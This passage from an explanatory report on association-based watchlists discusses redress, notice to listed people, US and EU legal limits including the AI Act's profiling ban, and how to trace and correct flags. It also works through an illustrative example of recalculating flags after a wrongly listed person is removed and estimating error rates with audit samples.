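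One remedy is to disclose part of the case in a better unclassified summary. Another, which the judge in Ibrahim's case suggested, is for agents to interview the person about the points of concern without revealing the details. A third is to show the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. According to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2024), Justice Gorsuch asked during the argument in Fikre's case whether the government could share enough with the judge in a secure room, and perhaps with cleared counsel. Britain and Canada use security-cleared special advocates in some cases, though these lawyers usually can't discuss the secret evidence with the person they represent.

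Arar's file shows why people need both a security-cleared lawyer and notice of the claims against them. A cleared lawyer could have seen that the "Islamic Extremist" label had no evidence behind it. But only Arar could easily have disproved the claim that he was near Washington on September 11, and he had to know about it to do so.

Every summary could also state whether the decision would stand without any of the links. This would reveal no source, and the person would know whether to explain a relationship or an action. Khalid's summary cited an association and a lack of candor, neither of which is a violent act, though the secret record may include one.

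When an agency restricts, reports or detains someone, it should normally notify them at once and give reasons. If that would endanger an investigation, an official outside it should be able to approve a delay of, say, 90 days, and should be allowed to renew the delay only on fresh grounds.

### Legal limits on association

US law restricts some actions that are based on association alone. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin. They also searched the customers and found heroin on one, Ventura Ybarra. The Supreme Court ruled the search unconstitutional because merely being near a suspect does not give police probable cause to search someone. The court judged the search by what the officers knew beforehand, even though their suspicion turned out to be correct.

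The rule depends on the circumstances. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car carrying three men, none of whom said whose it was. The court upheld a passenger's arrest because people in a small car are more likely to be acting together than customers in a public bar. Far fewer innocent people share a car with hidden cocaine than share a bar with a dealer.

*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) concerned a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, during which some supporters committed violence. The Supreme Court held that people are not liable for damages merely because they belong to a group with violent members. To hold someone liable for their membership, a court must find that the group itself has unlawful goals and that the person specifically intends to further them. Neither this case nor *Ybarra* directly forbids an agency from putting someone on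 a list. The effects of being listed may be less visible than those of a search but last much longer.

European Union law deals more directly with records. Under the 2016 directive on police data, police forces must distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted offenders, victims and others, including witnesses and suspects' contacts. They must also separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible, and if they have sent incorrect data, they must notify the recipients without delay. Under such rules, Arar would have been classed as a contact and the label as an unsupported assessment, and the October fax would have been a chance to correct it. However, "as far as possible" leaves police some room to put off difficult classifications.

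Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines say that an operator can't escape the ban by adding a token fact, and that any additional information must be substantial.

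If a police force scored Mara using only her lease and her flatmate's family, the ban would probably apply. The lease is an objective and verifiable fact, but has no direct link to a crime. A record that she carried rifle parts would probably make the exception apply. But the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for national security, so many intelligence watchlists fall outside it.

### Removing a flag and everything that depends on it

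To correct a mistake, an operator has to know where it went. The system should therefore store the full chain behind every flag, along with its permitted use and every recipient. Mara's record might read:

- **Seed:** Emil, listed for selling rifles; conduct last checked on 3 March
- **Chain:** Emil is Jonas's brother (family record); Jonas shares a flat with Mara (lease, 70% confidence in the match)
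- **Evidence of Mara's conduct:** none
- **Permitted use:** a second look at existing records; not grounds for refusing a job
- **Sent to:** airport vetting office, 10 March
- **Expires:** 8 June
- **Corrections:** name and phone number of the responsible officer

The permitted use and contact details are based on the Arar Commission's *List of Recommendations Arising from Factual Inquiry*, which proposed that caveats state who may use information, what restrictions apply and whom to contact about changing them. The record should also include the software version, so that an auditor can reproduce the flag.

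Deleting a cleared seed may leave some of the flags it produced in place. Suppose the police list Emil for selling rifles and Viktor because they confused him with a namesake. The program flags anyone linked to a listed person, then treats each flagged person as a new seed. When the police discover their mistake about Viktor, they delete his name, and the program removes any flag that no longer has a link or conduct to support it.

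| Person | Grounds for the flag | After deleting Viktor | After recalculating from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Brother of Emil | Flagged | Flagged |
| Tariq | Calls Emil and Viktor | Flagged | Flagged, with one link instead of two |
| Sam | Calls Viktor; carried rifle parts | Flagged | Flagged for conduct only |
| Olga | Paid Viktor; calls Pavel | Flagged because of Pavel | Cleared |
| Pavel | Lived with Viktor; calls Olga | Flagged because of Olga | Cleared |
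| Rosa | Works with Pavel | Flagged because of Pavel | Cleared |

Deleting Viktor removes none of the six flags. Olga and Pavel now stay flagged because of each other, and Rosa stays flagged because of Pavel. To fix this, the program has to withdraw every flag and recalculate from the seeds whose own conduct justifies their place on the list, which removes three flags. In the invented city, clearing one of the 20 seeds under the one-link rule would remove about 150 flags.

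The operator also has to correct anything derived from the old flags. A language model's summary may still contain "associate of a listed person", so the system should regenerate it from the corrected records. If Viktor was a training example, the operator should retrain the scoring model or at least check how much the scores change without his record.

Each recipient should get the correction automatically, pass it on to anyone it shared the flag with, and confirm that it has done both. If a recipient doesn't confirm, the sender should stop sharing such flags with it. This won't always work, as the US refusal to delist Arar shows, but it gives recipients a reason to cooperate.

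An expiry date can clear a flag from copies that a correction never reaches, provided that every recipient's software enforces it. A flag based only on links could last 90 days, which is plenty of time to recheck the records. The operator should renew it only if someone has found relevant conduct, because a link such as a lease does not become stronger evidence as time passes. After the flag expires, reviewers should not see "previously flagged" on the file, though an auditor may need a sealed copy to investigate mistakes or compensate people.

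A real accomplice's flag could expire before anyone has time to review it. To reduce this risk, the system can warn the investigator two weeks before a flag expires, and a supervisor can assign more staff to the case. If thousands of flags expire without review, the operator is producing more flags than it can use.

### Counting successful appeals

Appeals help identify mistakes, but they provide little information about people who don't appeal. Of the watchlist complaints that GAO counted, 88 led to removal. If an agency assumed that everyone who didn't complain belonged on the list, it would divide 88 by the roughly 6,000 Americans on it and report an error rate of only 1.5%. But most of those Americans had probably never learned that they were listed, and some who suspected it may have been afraid to complain or unable to afford a lawyer.

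To estimate the error rate among people who don't appeal, the operator can reopen a random sample of 200 of their flags and mix them with real appeals so reviewers can't tell them apart. If reviewers overturn 20 of the 200, about 10% of unappealed flags are wrong, with a plausible range of 7% to 15%. Reviewers need to look for new evidence as well as reread the file. The US center's redress staff did no additional fieldwork, according to the court in Ibrahim's case, so they could easily repeat an error in the original records.

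Delays can also make the results look better than they are, because an undecided appeal does not count as a mistake. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations on watchlist nominations and redress, including overall time limits for handling complaints. By August, agencies had fully carried out one of the 24.

The operator should publish how many people it flagged, how many it notified, how many appealed, how many appeals succeeded and how many are still pending, along with the typical time to a decision. It should also report how many recipients confirmed each correction. If it notifies nobody, it should report its rate of successful appeals as "unknown" instead of zero.
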